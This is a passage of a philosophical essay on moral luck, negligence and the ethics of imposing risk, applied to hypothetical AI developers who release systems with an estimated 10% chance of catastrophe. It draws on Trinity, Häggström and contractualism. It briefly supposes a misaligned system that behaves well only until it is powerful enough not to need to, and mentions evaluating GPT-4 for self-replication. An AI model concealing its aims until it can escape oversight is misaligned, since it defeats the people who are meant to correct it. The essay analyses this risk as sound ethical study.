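Enoch and Marmor discuss a case similar to D's, in which Cynthia drives as cautiously as possible but kills a pedestrian who crosses unexpectedly. They hold that she is not morally responsible for killing him. Hanna would probably agree that D is blameless. On Hanna's view, luck in results can affect how blameworthy someone is, but it cannot by itself make someone deserve blame rather than praise. That depends on things like how well the person responded to the reasons they had, and D responded well.

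Only the bottom row gives D any blame, and few philosophers would defend it in that form. But ordinary reactions can resemble it. Smith mentions a Roman law that made a man pay compensation if he lost control of a frightened horse and rode down a neighbour's slave. After such an accident, people say that he should never have ridden that horse. If he had refused to ride it, they would have called him timid. D could expect the same treatment. Somebody would find a test that D had not run, and it would then seem obvious that D should have run it.

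Smith thought that a careful person who kills by accident is "piacular, though not guilty". The term comes from ancient religion, in which people who trespassed on sacred ground had to atone even if they did so unknowingly. Enoch and Marmor are less sympathetic to the feeling that one must atone. They imagine that a hundred people will die unless you pull the right one of two handles, and you can't tell which it is. If you guess wrong, they think it would be irrational to reproach yourself, because, unlike most drivers, you have no reason to suspect that you were at fault. D's staff, however, could hardly rule out that they were at fault.

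Those who think results make a fault worse also have to say how much worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Sverdlik doubts that anyone can give a satisfactory account of exactly how results affect a person's moral status. Suppose D did overlook one minor check, and that this made it a hundredth as much at fault as A, which knowingly accepted a 10% risk. If D's oversight then causes a catastrophe, and that multiplies its blame by a thousand, D is ten times as blameworthy as A, which seems wrong. Limiting how much results can add could keep a small fault from outweighing a large one, but the limit would need a justification. Anyone who thinks results don't matter avoids this problem, because on their view D's small oversight is equally blameworthy whether or not disaster follows.

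### The firm that never had the chance

If A should get no credit for a lucky result, perhaps other firms should get none for lucky circumstances. Imagine a small firm whose managers would have deployed on the same evidence as A, with the same 10% estimate, but who never raised enough money to train a powerful system. They have endangered nobody because investors turned them down, not because they cared more than A about other people's safety.

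Zimmerman accepts that the small firm is as blameworthy as A. In his example, George shoots and kills his enemy, and Georg would freely have killed his own enemy in the same way if circumstances had allowed. Georg is responsible for nothing, so the scope of his responsibility is zero, but Zimmerman holds that he is responsible to the same degree as George because of what he would have done. He extends this to cases where Georg held back because he was too timid, or was deaf and never heard the insult that would have provoked him.

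Enoch and Marmor also resist circumstantial moral luck. They explain our reluctance to blame people like Georg by saying that we can never be as sure of what someone would have done as of what someone did. They point out that we judge people more harshly the closer they came to acting, which makes sense if we are looking for evidence of what they would have done. A firm that had trained its system and approved the launch before losing its data centre to a fire would attract more suspicion than one that had only talked about building such a system. Talk is poor evidence in either direction, so a small firm's condemnation of A's recklessness doesn't show that it would have resisted A's temptation, which it has never faced.

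Zimmerman's position has a serious drawback, though. Andrew Khoury notes in *Moral Luck*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, that for nearly any possible action, there are some circumstances in which a given person would freely have done it. On Zimmerman's view, nearly everyone is therefore both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy. This would remove the difference in blame between A and C as well as the one between A and B, since C might have gambled if it had had impatient investors or a bolder founder, and A might have been careful if it had had C's.

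In one of Hanna's counterexamples, Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes care not to. He seems less blameworthy than someone who breaks the promise. Similarly, a firm might know that it would gamble if it ever had a finished system, and therefore give an outside board a veto over every release. If we judged the firm by what it would do without the veto, we would blame it as much as A and ignore the most responsible thing it had done.

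Hanna objects to the reply that only circumstances outside a person's control should count. On that view, Jimmy would become as blameworthy as a promise-breaker on the day the restaurant closed, because whether he drove past it while it was open would then be outside his control. This is absurd, and it would also make his blameworthiness depend on luck.

Hanna's other main example is Jenny, who lives in an isolated, peaceful utopia and has never developed the traits that help people resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived somewhere like Nazi Germany. Hanna denies that Jenny is as culpable as a real collaborator, because such circumstances are so remote from her life that she has little reason to prepare for them. The small firm seems to fall between Jenny and Georg. If it is trying to build a powerful system, it has good reason to think about what it would do with one. We can criticise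 the firm as it is now for not doing so, though more mildly than A deserves.

Hartman adds a case about what blame is for. Charles likes gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would be so distraught that he would go to a casino and lose the family's savings. An angel tells his wife, Jan, that he would do this, and she starts blaming him for it. Charles would be baffled, because he finds gambling away one's savings repugnant and has neither done it nor planned to. Blame normally protests against an attitude that someone has shown, and Charles has shown no such attitude. The case is less helpful with the small firm if its managers openly say that a 10% risk would be acceptable. We could then object to what they believe and say, but they have still not exposed anyone to the risk.

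There may also be no fact about what the small firm would have done. Some philosophers think that if a choice is free, nothing settles how it would have gone in circumstances that never arose. This worry is more concrete for a company, whose decision might depend on the vote of a director it has never had occasion to appoint. Zimmerman falls back on probabilities. If there is a 99% probability that Georg would freely have killed, then either he is 99% as responsible as George or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Hanna objects that if Georg would only probably have killed, he might not have done so even with a clear shot. In that case luck is not the only difference between him and George. And if Georg gets a clear shot and decides not to take it, he is obviously not 99% as responsible as a murderer, even though it was true that he would probably shoot.

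### Is luck after a choice different from luck before it?

If these objections succeed, the small firm is less to blame than A partly because of luck. Moore thinks it follows that A is less to blame than B because of luck, on the grounds that luck is relevant either everywhere or nowhere. Hartman agrees with the conclusion but thinks Moore has merely restated what he needs to prove, and offers an argument from analogy instead.

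Hartman compares three assassins who had the same plan and would all have fired if they could. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and cannot take her shot. Off-Target shoots, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Bullseye shoots and kills her target. Off-Target seems more blameworthy than Sneezy, although only the sneezing fit separates them. Hartman argues that the comparison between Off-Target and Bullseye is very similar. In each pair, the two women have much the same intentions, luck separates them, and the event that makes the difference (the shot in the first pair, the death in the second) depends on a voluntary choice. So if luck that prevents a shot can affect how blameworthy someone is, we have some reason to think that luck that prevents a death can too.

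The small firm, A and B correspond to Sneezy, Off-Target and Bullseye, and the obvious reply is the same for both series. Off-Target and Bullseye performed the same free action, which Sneezy did not perform. Likewise, A and B both chose to expose people to danger, and the small firm did not. Hartman anticipates this reply and says that it begs the question unless there is some independent reason to think that blameworthiness depends only on what people freely do.

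There may be a reason to judge people by the choices they actually make, rather than by the results or by what they would have chosen in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2019 argument by David Enoch about a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge how rational her choice was given the team she had, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch thinks we can judge moral choices in the same way, and that we have reason to care about such judgments because they predict future behaviour better than a single result does.

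The reply is not decisive. Hartman could say that whether a coach is rational is a different question from whether a killer is blameworthy, so the analogy assumes what it needs to show. But the reply makes the middle position reasonably attractive. On that position, A is more to blame than the small firm, because A made the choice, and as much to blame as B, because B made the same choice. Khoury describes such views as drawing a line between kinds of luck, and reports the standard complaint that both kinds are beyond the person's control. Anyone who holds the middle position has to admit this while maintaining that luck can determine which moral tests we face but not how well we did on them.

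### What would the outcome have to do to excuse A?

The safe result would excuse A only if it made A less blameworthy than B and also removed A's blame altogether. Hartman, Moore and Hanna defend versions of the first claim but give no support to the second. In Hartman's example, Off-Target hits only a bird, but she is still to blame for trying to kill someone.

Some philosophers think A is blameless because they believe luck affects so much of our lives that nobody deserves blame for anything. But this view would also excuse B, and it would have excused A even if A's system had caused a catastrophe.

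Most other defences A might offer would apply equally to B. A might argue that the gamble was justified because every alternative was at least as dangerous. But Enoch and Marmor agree that someone who takes a justified gamble is not to blame if it goes badly, so B would not be to blame either. A might also say that it had been too pessimistic, and that the evidence supported a much lower figure than 10%. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, stresses that a commitment to other people's welfare includes the often difficult work of assessing probabilities and allowing for one's own fallibility. If A had done that work and reached a lower figure, it would have a serious defence. But A went ahead believing the risk was 10%, and B had the same evidence.

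A could also point out that its own staff would have died in a catastrophe. Smith distinguished a man who throws a stone into the street, exposing others to a danger no sane person would choose to face, from a careless man who "treats his neighbours as he treats himself" and deserves some blame but no punishment. A's staff accepted the danger for themselves, so perhaps they showed less contempt than the stone-thrower. However, they had a choice about it and stood to gain much more than most of the people they endangered. B's staff were in the same position.

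Henning Jensen's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, comes closest to favoring A over B. He thinks that a negligent driver who hits a child and one who doesn't are equally culpable, but that we have practical reasons to go easier on the lucky one. Everybody takes some risks, and if we blamed people fully for every lapse that happened to do no harm, we would demand so much care that nobody could function. This argument is sensible for driving but much weaker for a company that weighed up a 10% chance of catastrophe and accepted it, since people can easily get through life without doing that. Even where the argument applies, it would justify expressing less blame toward A, but A would still be as culpable as B.

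## If the system was safe all along, was anyone put at risk?

B can make most of the same defences as A, but only A can argue that it never put anyone's life at risk, even though it thought it had. This is because A's system was aligned on the day of release and B's was not.

When someone rolls a die for another person's life, the outcome is open until the die stops. A's release seems different, because training had already given the system its aims, and those aims were harmless. A's executives were like guides who lead a party across a meadow they believe is a minefield. We can criticise the guides for being willing to do this, but nobody in the party was in danger. If so, A doesn't need to claim that the good result excuses its gamble, because it didn't gamble with anyone's safety.

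The same reasoning has an odd consequence for B, whose system was dangerous from the start. If the facts at release had already settled the outcome, B unknowingly made a catastrophe certain rather than taking a 10% risk.

### What release settled and what it left open

An AI system's behavior depends partly on the system and partly on the situations it meets. At release, A had settled at most the first. What people would ask of the system, what tools they would connect it to, and whether somebody would steal and retrain it were still open. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that no finite testing can cover all the situations a model may meet in use. Leading models have also tended to show new capabilities for months after their release.

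If A's system would have behaved acceptably in any situation, its own aims were never going to cause a catastrophe. But a system can also have a flaw that only a rare situation would bring out. People who live with such a system are in real danger even if that situation never arises, because whether it arises is a matter of chance.

Suppose that A's 10% estimate came from three possibilities:

- a 72% chance that the system was aligned;
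- an 8% chance that it had a flaw that ordinary use was certain to bring out;
- a 20% chance that it had a flaw that only a rare situation would bring out, with a one in ten chance of that situation arising.

The chance of catastrophe is then 0.08 + (0.2 × 0.1), or 10%. If years pass and nothing goes wrong, this rules out the flaw that ordinary use would have exposed, but it barely counts against the hidden flaw. The probability of a hidden flaw is now 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 20%. Even if A has a perfect record, there is still a one in five chance that people were in danger the whole time.

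### Two kinds of probability

Even if A's system was aligned in every respect, whether anyone was at risk depends on which kind of probability we mean. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta describe the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's contrast between evidential probability, which they call epistemic, and objective probability, which does not depend on anyone's evidence. The evidential probability that A's system would cause a catastrophe was 10% and the objective probability was zero, and these figures are consistent.

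Evidential probability also differs from what the executives believed. If they had convinced themselves that the risk was 1%, the evidence would still have supported 10%, and their complacency would not have made the release safer.

A's objection assumes that only objective probability counts as real risk, but it is hard to say what the objective probability of a single event is. Perry uses relative frequency, the proportion of similar acts that cause harm. Perhaps ten in every hundred releases with test results like A's would end in catastrophe, while no release of a system with exactly A's internals would. Perry thinks there is "nothing magical" about which class of similar acts we choose, and that we generally use the narrowest one for which we have reasonably accurate figures. On this view, the probability we assign to A's release depends on what we know.

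Determinism makes this worse. If earlier events fix everything that happens, the probability of harm within a narrow enough class of acts is always zero or one. A man who plays Russian roulette on someone else and lands on an empty chamber would then have imposed no risk.

Russian roulette raises the same problem without determinism, even if A replies that a fact about its own system is much more definite than a fact about the entire history of the universe. By the time the player pulls the trigger, the cylinder has stopped spinning and the bullet either is or is not under the hammer, which anyone could find out by looking. If a settled but unknown fact meant that there had been no gamble, nobody would ever have gambled at Russian roulette. We also wouldn't think better of a player who had spun the cylinder a week earlier.

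### Jackson's drug case

A well-known example shows why evidential probability matters when deciding what to do. In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) adapted it from Donald Regan. Holly Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, discusses a version to which Michael Zimmerman added numbers.

Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has a mild drug that is certain to cure him partially. She also has two stronger drugs, X and Y. X would cure him completely and Y would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

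| Jill's choice | Possible results on her evidence | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug X | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug Y | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For each of the stronger drugs it is (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25.

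Suppose that Jill gives John drug X and he recovers completely. She chose the option with the best actual result, yet any colleague who knew what she knew would be appalled. She had exactly as much reason to choose Y, so by the same reasoning she could just as easily have killed him. "Give him the drug that will cure him" would have been excellent advice, but she had no way of following it. A conscientious doctor would give the mild drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better. This conclusion hardly depends on the exact numbers, since an even chance of X being the cure would match the mild drug only if John's death had a value of +30, which is absurd.

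A's position is similar. Say that a safe early release is worth 50, a safe release after C's precautions is worth 40, and a catastrophe is worth −V. If C's precautions reduce the risk to 1%, the expected values are:

- for A: (0.9 × 50) − 0.1V = 45 − 0.1V
- for C: (0.99 × 40) − 0.01V = 39.6 − 0.01V

A's choice has the higher expected value only if V is less than 60, meaning that a catastrophe would be only slightly worse than a safe early release is good. If waiting were dangerous, C's option would have a lower value and the comparison would change. But A would have to show that danger using the evidence it had when it chose. Learning later that its system was aligned would not help A, just as learning that X was the cure would not help Jill.

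### What if rightness depends on the facts?

Some philosophers think the right act is the one that is actually best. On this view, Jill ought to have given John drug X, whether or not she could have known it was best. Zimmerman objects that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. A conscientious Jill would give the mild drug, knowing it is not the best option, so giving it cannot be wrong. Zimmerman concludes that people ought to do what has the highest expected value given their evidence.

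Holly Smith thinks Zimmerman's argument proves too much. In her example, Harry, another doctor, is treating a woman with a tremor and has no idea how likely the various outcomes are. The worst result of doing nothing scores −30, while the worst results of his two treatments score −110 and −160. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but does not say which treatment does. Harry might still conscientiously do nothing, to avoid the risk of his patient losing the use of a hand. By Zimmerman's reasoning, expected value would be the wrong standard too, and Harry ought to avoid the worst outcome instead. One could then repeat the argument against that rule. Smith concludes that the argument cannot establish any account of what people ought to do. Feldman similarly warns utilitarians against adopting expected utility in the hope of making their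 theory more practical.

Real developers face a difficulty more like Harry's than Jill's. Häggström notes that nobody has reliable estimates of the probability that releasing a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The 10% figure in A's case makes the choice look more precise than a real one would be.

Zimmerman's argument doesn't refute the view that rightness depends on the facts, but that view does little to help A. Its defenders can distinguish two senses of "ought". They can say that Jill objectively ought to have given John drug X, but that subjectively, given what she believed, she ought to have given him the mild drug. Zimmerman complains that this leaves Jill with two answers when she wanted one. But she can act only on the subjective answer, because she doesn't know which drug she objectively ought to give.

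They can also blame Jill for giving drug X. She did the best thing available, but she was willing to accept an even chance of killing a man to clear up his skin. Likewise, they might say that A's release was objectively right and still blame A for being willing to accept the danger. If A insists that only the facts matter, it must also accept that D acted wrongly, despite taking every reasonable precaution. Most of us would judge D by what it could have known, and to be consistent we should judge A the same way.

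### Is being put at risk a harm?

A may have acted wrongly without harming anyone. Philosophers who discuss this question often focus on "pure" risks, which never lead to injury and which the people exposed don't know about. They usually define harm as a setback to someone's interests.

*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) argues that a risk can be a harm in itself. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one on them makes them worse off even if nothing else happens. Finkelstein means objective risk, so whether A harmed anyone depends on which releases we compare its release with. If we compare it with releases that had similar test results, A exposed people to a 10% risk and harmed all of them. If we compare it only with releases of equally harmless systems, A harmed nobody.

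Perry argues that risk is not a harm, partly because of cases much like A's. Suppose the evidence supports a 25% probability of injury, but the objective probability turns out to have been zero. Perry thinks we would say it was reasonable to believe there was a risk, but there was none, so nobody was harmed. He also thinks that whether someone has been harmed should not depend on how much we know. If he is right, the people who lived under A's deployment were unharmed.

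However, Perry himself thinks responsibility depends on evidential probability. Handfield and Pisciotta agree, and argue that exposing people to a risk can wrong them even if it does not harm them. If we later discovered that the laws of physics had guaranteed the Russian roulette player an empty chamber, we would still say he had acted wrongly, because he could not have known that.

John Oberdiek argues that risk harms people by reducing their safe options. If someone sets a trap on a path, you lose the option of walking there safely, even if you never go that way. Oberdiek judges risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use, so his account could apply to A even if the system was safe all along. People who lived under A's deployment could not choose a life free of A's gamble.

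Rowe replies in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that evidential risk cannot take away an option as a real trap does. In his example, Beth wants to kill Adam, so she loads what she believes is a live round into one of a revolver's six chambers, aims at him and pulls the trigger. The round is actually a blank. Rowe thinks that Beth wrongs Adam but does not harm him, since the risk exists only in her mind. On this view, A's deployment was like a path with no trap on it that people had good reason to think was dangerous.

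In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) raises another problem for Oberdiek. If someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping housemate, it is unclear which of the housemate's options this takes away. Babies do not yet make autonomous choices, but exposing them to risk matters just as much. Bowen also doubts Finkelstein's suggestion that risk harms people because they want not to be at risk, since we normally want to avoid risk only because we don't want to be hurt. Bowen concludes that risk matters morally for some other reason.

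In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) argues that some risks harm people by denying their dignity. But Placani restricts the argument to people who impose a risk because they intend harm, and A did not intend harm.

Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* defends the idea that risk can be a harm, but its defence supports A's objection. Stefánsson defines objective probability as the best judgement anyone could make if they knew all the relevant facts. Like temperature, it then depends on the world and not on what anyone happens to think. But if someone who knew all those facts could be certain that no harm would occur, there is no objective risk. On this account, A harmed nobody if its system was fully aligned, but did harm people if the system had a hidden flaw and the facts left open whether anything would trigger it.

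If A's system was aligned, it is therefore more plausible that A wronged people than that A harmed them. This may make some difference, since Rowe thinks that imposing a risk is less seriously wrong if the risk is not itself a harm. But the discussion is only about pure risks, and a risk as large as A's might not stay secret. If A's estimate became public, people might lose sleep, move house or give up their plans. A's system could cause these ordinary harms even if it was aligned.

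### The Trinity test

Something similar happened during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release more energy. The fear was that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Physics Today, the scientists also considered reactions between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Robert Oppenheimer called Teller's suggestion "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

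The first nuclear test, known as Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945. It did not ignite the atmosphere, and we now know that it could not have.

Häggström uses Trinity as a precedent for releasing AI without knowing that it is safe. He quotes a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which ends with a call for more research, and writes that the test went ahead despite this uncertainty. But the report dates from 1946, the year after the test, so the people who approved Trinity could not have ignored its warning and had to rely on earlier calculations. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* relays Bethe's account that physicists knew before the test that ignition was impossible, and that Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on it. Bethe was defending work he had helped to do, but his account at least suggests that the scientists had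 not left the question open.

The 1946 report is an example of a strong argument for safety. Konopinski and his colleagues compared the energy burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would radiate away. Where they were uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei would react with each other, so they assumed an effective target size of 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area used in nuclear physics). In experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen, the figure had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. Even so, they found that the air would always lose more energy than it gained.

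"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a fusion reaction to spread through the air. However, it called further work "highly desirable" because of the complexity of its argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The safety margin became much smaller at extremely high temperatures, which only far larger bombs could have produced.

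If Oppenheimer had had a bomb in 1942, it would plainly have been reckless to detonate it on the afternoon Teller asked whether it could ignite the atmosphere, even though the objective probability of ignition was zero. That probability was the same in 1945, but by then calculations had given the physicists good reason to think the atmosphere would not burn.

If Bethe was right, the scientists were more like C than A, at least on this danger. If they thought there was a 10% chance of ending life on Earth and went ahead anyway, what we now know about nitrogen would not excuse them.

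Häggström's other example is closer to A's situation. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources without human help, but called for further research into such risks. This caveat accompanied the release, so OpenAI knew about the remaining uncertainty when it decided to deploy the model. It had also tested the model but, like A, it had no equivalent of the physicists' calculation, in which even exaggerated assumptions gave a reassuring answer.

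By the time Konopinski and his colleagues wrote their report, at least three atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere. They still wanted more research, because a much larger bomb would heat the air further. Likewise, A's safe release does not show that its next system, which may be far more capable, will be safe.

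## How much risk may a developer impose on people who have not agreed to it?

A may have wronged people by exposing them to a 10% chance of catastrophe, but exposing people to risk can't always be wrong. Someone driving to work might kill a pedestrian, yet nobody thinks this makes driving forbidden. A's critics have to explain how releasing the system differs from driving, and the size of the risk is only part of the answer.

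### Why there is no right against all risk

In "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. Philosophers dispute whether both claims can be true, but hardly anyone denies the second. If her neighbour had an absolute right against every risk, Thomson would never have been permitted to use her stove.

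*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways around this difficulty. The right might cover only risks above some threshold, or it might cover all risks but allow people to infringe it sometimes, in which case they owe compensation. The second idea is little use to a developer, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

Thresholds have their own problems, which Martin Smith illustrates with two cases in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. In one, a man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at someone who is asleep. With six chambers, the chance of killing the sleeper is one in 600,000. In the other, someone makes toast, which could start a fire that kills a neighbour. With enough revolvers, the man would be less likely to kill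 someone than the person making toast, but we may use force to stop him and not to stop the person making toast.

In the second case, from David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond gives his one neighbour a one in a thousand chance of harm. Dumping it in a river gives each of a million people a one in a million chance, and if these risks are independent, the chance that somebody is harmed is about 63%. A limit on individual risk set between these two levels would forbid dumping the chemical in the pond but allow dumping it in the river.

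McCarthy suggests that playing Russian roulette on someone is worse than making toast because the player intends to impose a risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play the 100,000-revolver game on his neighbour in exchange for toast. He wants only the toast, but he is hardly better than a player who enjoys the danger. Similarly, it is not much of a defence that A never wanted to endanger anyone, because what A was willing to endanger them for matters more.

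Smith proposes that risk depends on what is normal as well as what is probable. Roughly, if a toaster starts a fatal fire, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, whereas a loaded revolver that fires is working normally. A's release looks more like the revolver. If nobody has a method that reliably produces aligned systems, a misaligned one would be bad but would need no special explanation.

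Driving also differs from A's release because most of the people it endangers use roads themselves and can vote for the politicians who set speed limits, so they get something in return for the risk and have some say over it.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins his case against AI developers by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four of you. You would refuse. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5.

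Häggström notes three differences between the two cases: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three mean that Altman should show even more restraint than the driver. He is clearly right about the third. But an unknown probability could be below 1% as well as above it, and a useful AI model offers people much more than five minutes each. The taxi example shows that some benefits are too small to justify a 1% risk of death, but it doesn't show how large a benefit would have to be to justify that risk.

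No one would object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström points out that crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. So the limit must lie somewhere above that. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000,

which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

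He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is the kind of reasoning behind Pascal's Wager, and decision theorists still disagree about when to trust it. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future. If we count them too, the same one in a million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. With Bostrom's largest estimates, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ looks intolerable, which would rule out everyday acts such as crossing the street.

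Expected value also counts benefits. If a model with a one in a million risk helped researchers find a drug that saved 20,000 people, releasing it would have positive expected value. The calculation does not depend on who gains, who loses or whether anyone asked them. None of this helps A's case much, because a 10% risk is too large for the doubts about Pascal's Wager to apply, and if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is 800 million.

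### The Faust parameter

Häggström says that each person has to judge what probability of human extinction is acceptable, and he calls this number the person's Faust parameter. The term comes from *Should GPT exist?*, a 2023 post by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%, which Häggström takes to mean that a lower risk of extinction would not justify halting AI development.

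Aaronson's narrower definition was the probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said that his own figure "might be as high as 0.02". That figure reflects only the value of knowledge, and it might be different if the benefits also included cures or protection from other dangers.

Some readers took the 2% as an estimate of how dangerous AI is. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it wasn't, but separately put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2% as well. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". *On being wrong about AI* jokingly describes his estimate as the geometric mean of the 50% that his rationalist friends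 would think sane and the 0.1% that his other friends would (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022).

A developer needs to know both how much risk there is and how much would be worth taking. Even then, Aaronson's parameter measures only what Aaronson would accept. Häggström doesn't give his own, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

### What happens when developers keep releasing systems

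A 2% limit could apply to each release or to all releases combined. Häggström warns that if Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably do so again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies may do the same. If each release independently has a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 50% after 35 releases, to 49.3%.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that the safety of every release depends on one unknown fact, such as whether alignment is easy. There is a 98% chance that it is easy and every release is safe, and a 2% chance that it is hard and the first release is fatal. The total risk is then 2%, however many systems developers release.

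In an intermediate case, there might be a 20% chance that alignment is hard, and if it is, each release has a 10% chance of causing extinction. A single release still carries a 2% risk, but the total risk across all releases can never exceed 20%.

| Number of releases | Independent risks | 20% chance that alignment is hard | One fact settles everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 2% |
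| 35 | 51% | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 20% | 2% |

Häggström's conclusion that humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases therefore requires the risks to be largely independent. They probably aren't, because developers use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. In the middle column, each safe release is also evidence that alignment is not hard. After ten safe releases, the chance that it is hard falls from 20% to 8%, and the risk from the next release falls from 2% to 0.8%.

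But this does not make the first release any safer. If one fact determines whether every release is safe, the first developer takes the whole 2% risk on everyone's behalf, and later developers take none. A single fact is also unlikely to determine this when each system is more capable than the last. A system might behave well only until it is powerful enough not to need to, in which case ten safe releases would be weak evidence that the eleventh is safe.

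In practice, the risk limit should cover the whole series of releases. Keeping the total risk of 35 independent releases to 2% would mean allowing each one a risk of about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. A developer that takes the full 2% risk on a single release leaves no room under the limit for its next system or for anyone else's.

### Each person's prospects or the victims' losses

Expected-value calculations add up everyone's gains and losses. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, does not allow this. Under this theory, an action is right only if we can justify it to each person, using principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If a woman will die without our help, we must save her, even if we could instead spare any number of people a headache.

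Contractualists disagree about what people can complain of when an action is merely risky. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example from Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless we choose one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none.
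- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 whose names we know.

Frick looks at each child's prospects beforehand, or ex ante. Say that for one child, Ann, a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell each of them that vaccine 2 was in their best interest. We can't say this to the 1,000 named children under vaccine 3, so Frick rejects vaccine 3.

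The rival ex post view is based on the losses of the people who end up harmed. About 1,000 children will die under vaccine 2, and each will lose far more than the use of a leg, so on this view vaccine 1 is the better choice.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on whether we know who the victims are. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose between two options. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose heavier glass will stop the bullets but crack, disfiguring the hostages and reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the box made of ordinary glass, contractualists will tell you to save her.

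Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. A hostage's prospects are 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box, and (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should now let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this difference.

AI developers rarely know who their systems will harm, so Frick's view would often be more lenient towards them. Developers might even seem to benefit from not finding out. But for Frick, only justifiable limits on what we can spend would excuse us from running an expensive test to identify the victims.

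The ex post view, by contrast, seems to prohibit many valuable activities, presumably because almost anything done on a large scale eventually kills someone. *The Luckless and the Doomed* admits this but still defends the view. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why we owe compensation to the victims of risky but useful practices. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under, which would give people an objection to A even though its system was safe. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead discounts complaints by objective risk, so if that risk was zero, A could again say that nobody has a complaint.

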